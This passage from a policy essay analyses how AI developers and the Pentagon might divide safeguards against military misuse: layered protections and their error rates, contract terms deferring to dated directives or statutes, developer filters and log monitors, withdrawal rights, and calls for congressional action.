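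The two layers stop more misuse if removing one doesn't remove the other. Suppose the agency head still has an even chance of removing each layer, but has to succeed at each separately. The two layers then stop the misuse 47.5 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, and the gain from developer safeguards rises from 10 points to 17.5. A statute helps keep the layers separate because an agency head cannot repeal it. A refusal trained into the model also helps, unless the agency holds the weights and can retrain it. Several suppliers with the same limit would also be harder to replace than one.

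The formula leaves out how hard it is to remove a layer. An official can sign a waiver in secret, but removing Anthropic's limits took weeks of public conflict and led to two lawsuits. An official who wants to keep a misuse quiet might give up rather than start such a conflict. In other cases, the formula may overstate the protection, because the layers can fail for the same reason. A request that looks like routine analysis could get past both an agency lawyer and a developer's filter.

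If government rules and a developer's safeguards each wrongly block 5 percent of legitimate requests, independently of each other, together they block 9.75 percent. These errors are an annoyance in routine office work, but during an attack they could lead to deaths. A developer therefore has a strong reason to keep its own safeguards narrow, especially where government rules already work well.

### Middle positions

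A developer can accept the government's rules as they stood on a particular date, as OpenAI says it did. This does little harm if the rules later get stricter, because officials have to follow the new rules anyway. Astral Codex Ten's contributors doubt that it works in OpenAI's case, because the contract begins by permitting "all lawful purposes" and a later reference to a dated directive may not override that permission. Even with the text fixed, the Pentagon's lawyers could decide next year that the same words allow more.

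A developer would get more protection by copying the rule it relies on into the contract, with definitions, instead of only citing it. Like other presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 creates no enforceable rights, but if a contract repeated the White House's bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance, the developer could at least claim a breach. The Pentagon should also be fairly easy to persuade, because it would only be promising to follow the president's policy.

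A more ambitious option is for the developer to keep technical controls. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's filters and its control of the servers may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement because, unlike a lawsuit, they can stop a use as it happens. But she asks which term takes precedence if a filter blocks a use the contract allows. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That makes the protection depend on OpenAI staying ahead of competitors that offer fewer restrictions.

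NSPM-11 makes filters that block prompts hard to sell, because they let a company prevent a use. The developer could ask the agency to approve each filter in advance, or hand over control of the filters, though they would then be a government safeguard. If the developer settles for a monitor that only keeps records, the contract could require that the logs go to an inspector general, so that someone other than the user sees them.

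A right to withdraw has similar problems. Withdrawing removes the model from every use, including the harmless ones, and usually happens after the misuse. The developer may also be unable to withdraw it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. NSPM-11 has since made that stance policy, so a right to switch off an installed model is now the hardest of the middle positions to get the government to accept.

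A company can still ask for a right to stop supplying new versions after a notice period, while leaving the installed model in place. That would meet the military's main concern, which is losing a tool mid-operation. An old model also loses much of its value within a year or so, which gives the developer some leverage. The contract would need to state this right explicitly. According to Tillipman, Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible type of contract that falls outside the usual procurement rules and has only the dispute procedures that the parties negotiate.

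The developer could also defer only to statutes and keep its own limits wherever the executive branch can change the rules alone. The argument for deference supports this approach better than it supports an "any lawful use" term, because the company would be deferring to Congress rather than to the official who wants to use the model. For now, this would change little for the two uses Anthropic refused, because no statute clearly settles either one. The developer could defer on much more if Congress passed the pending limits on autonomous weapons and military surveillance.

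NSPM-11 does not expressly forbid this position, because a contractual limit gives a company no technical control over a fielded system. But Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" term in the Pentagon's AI contracts, and under NSPM-11 officials could cite repeated resistance as a reason to end contracts. To hold this position, a company would probably need to offer something the government badly wants. Breaking Defense noted that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model and that NSPM-11's waivers could allow that use to continue.

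Most developers don't have that much leverage, which is one reason several critics of both sides want Congress to act. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) calls for new legal restrictions on military uses that the public finds unacceptable, and for stronger legal protections around government procurement. The procurement protections would help even a developer that wants to defer, because a company that can refuse a term without risking its other business can negotiate over which rules it will rely on. Without that security, a company that fears exclusion may have to accept whatever the Pentagon offers.
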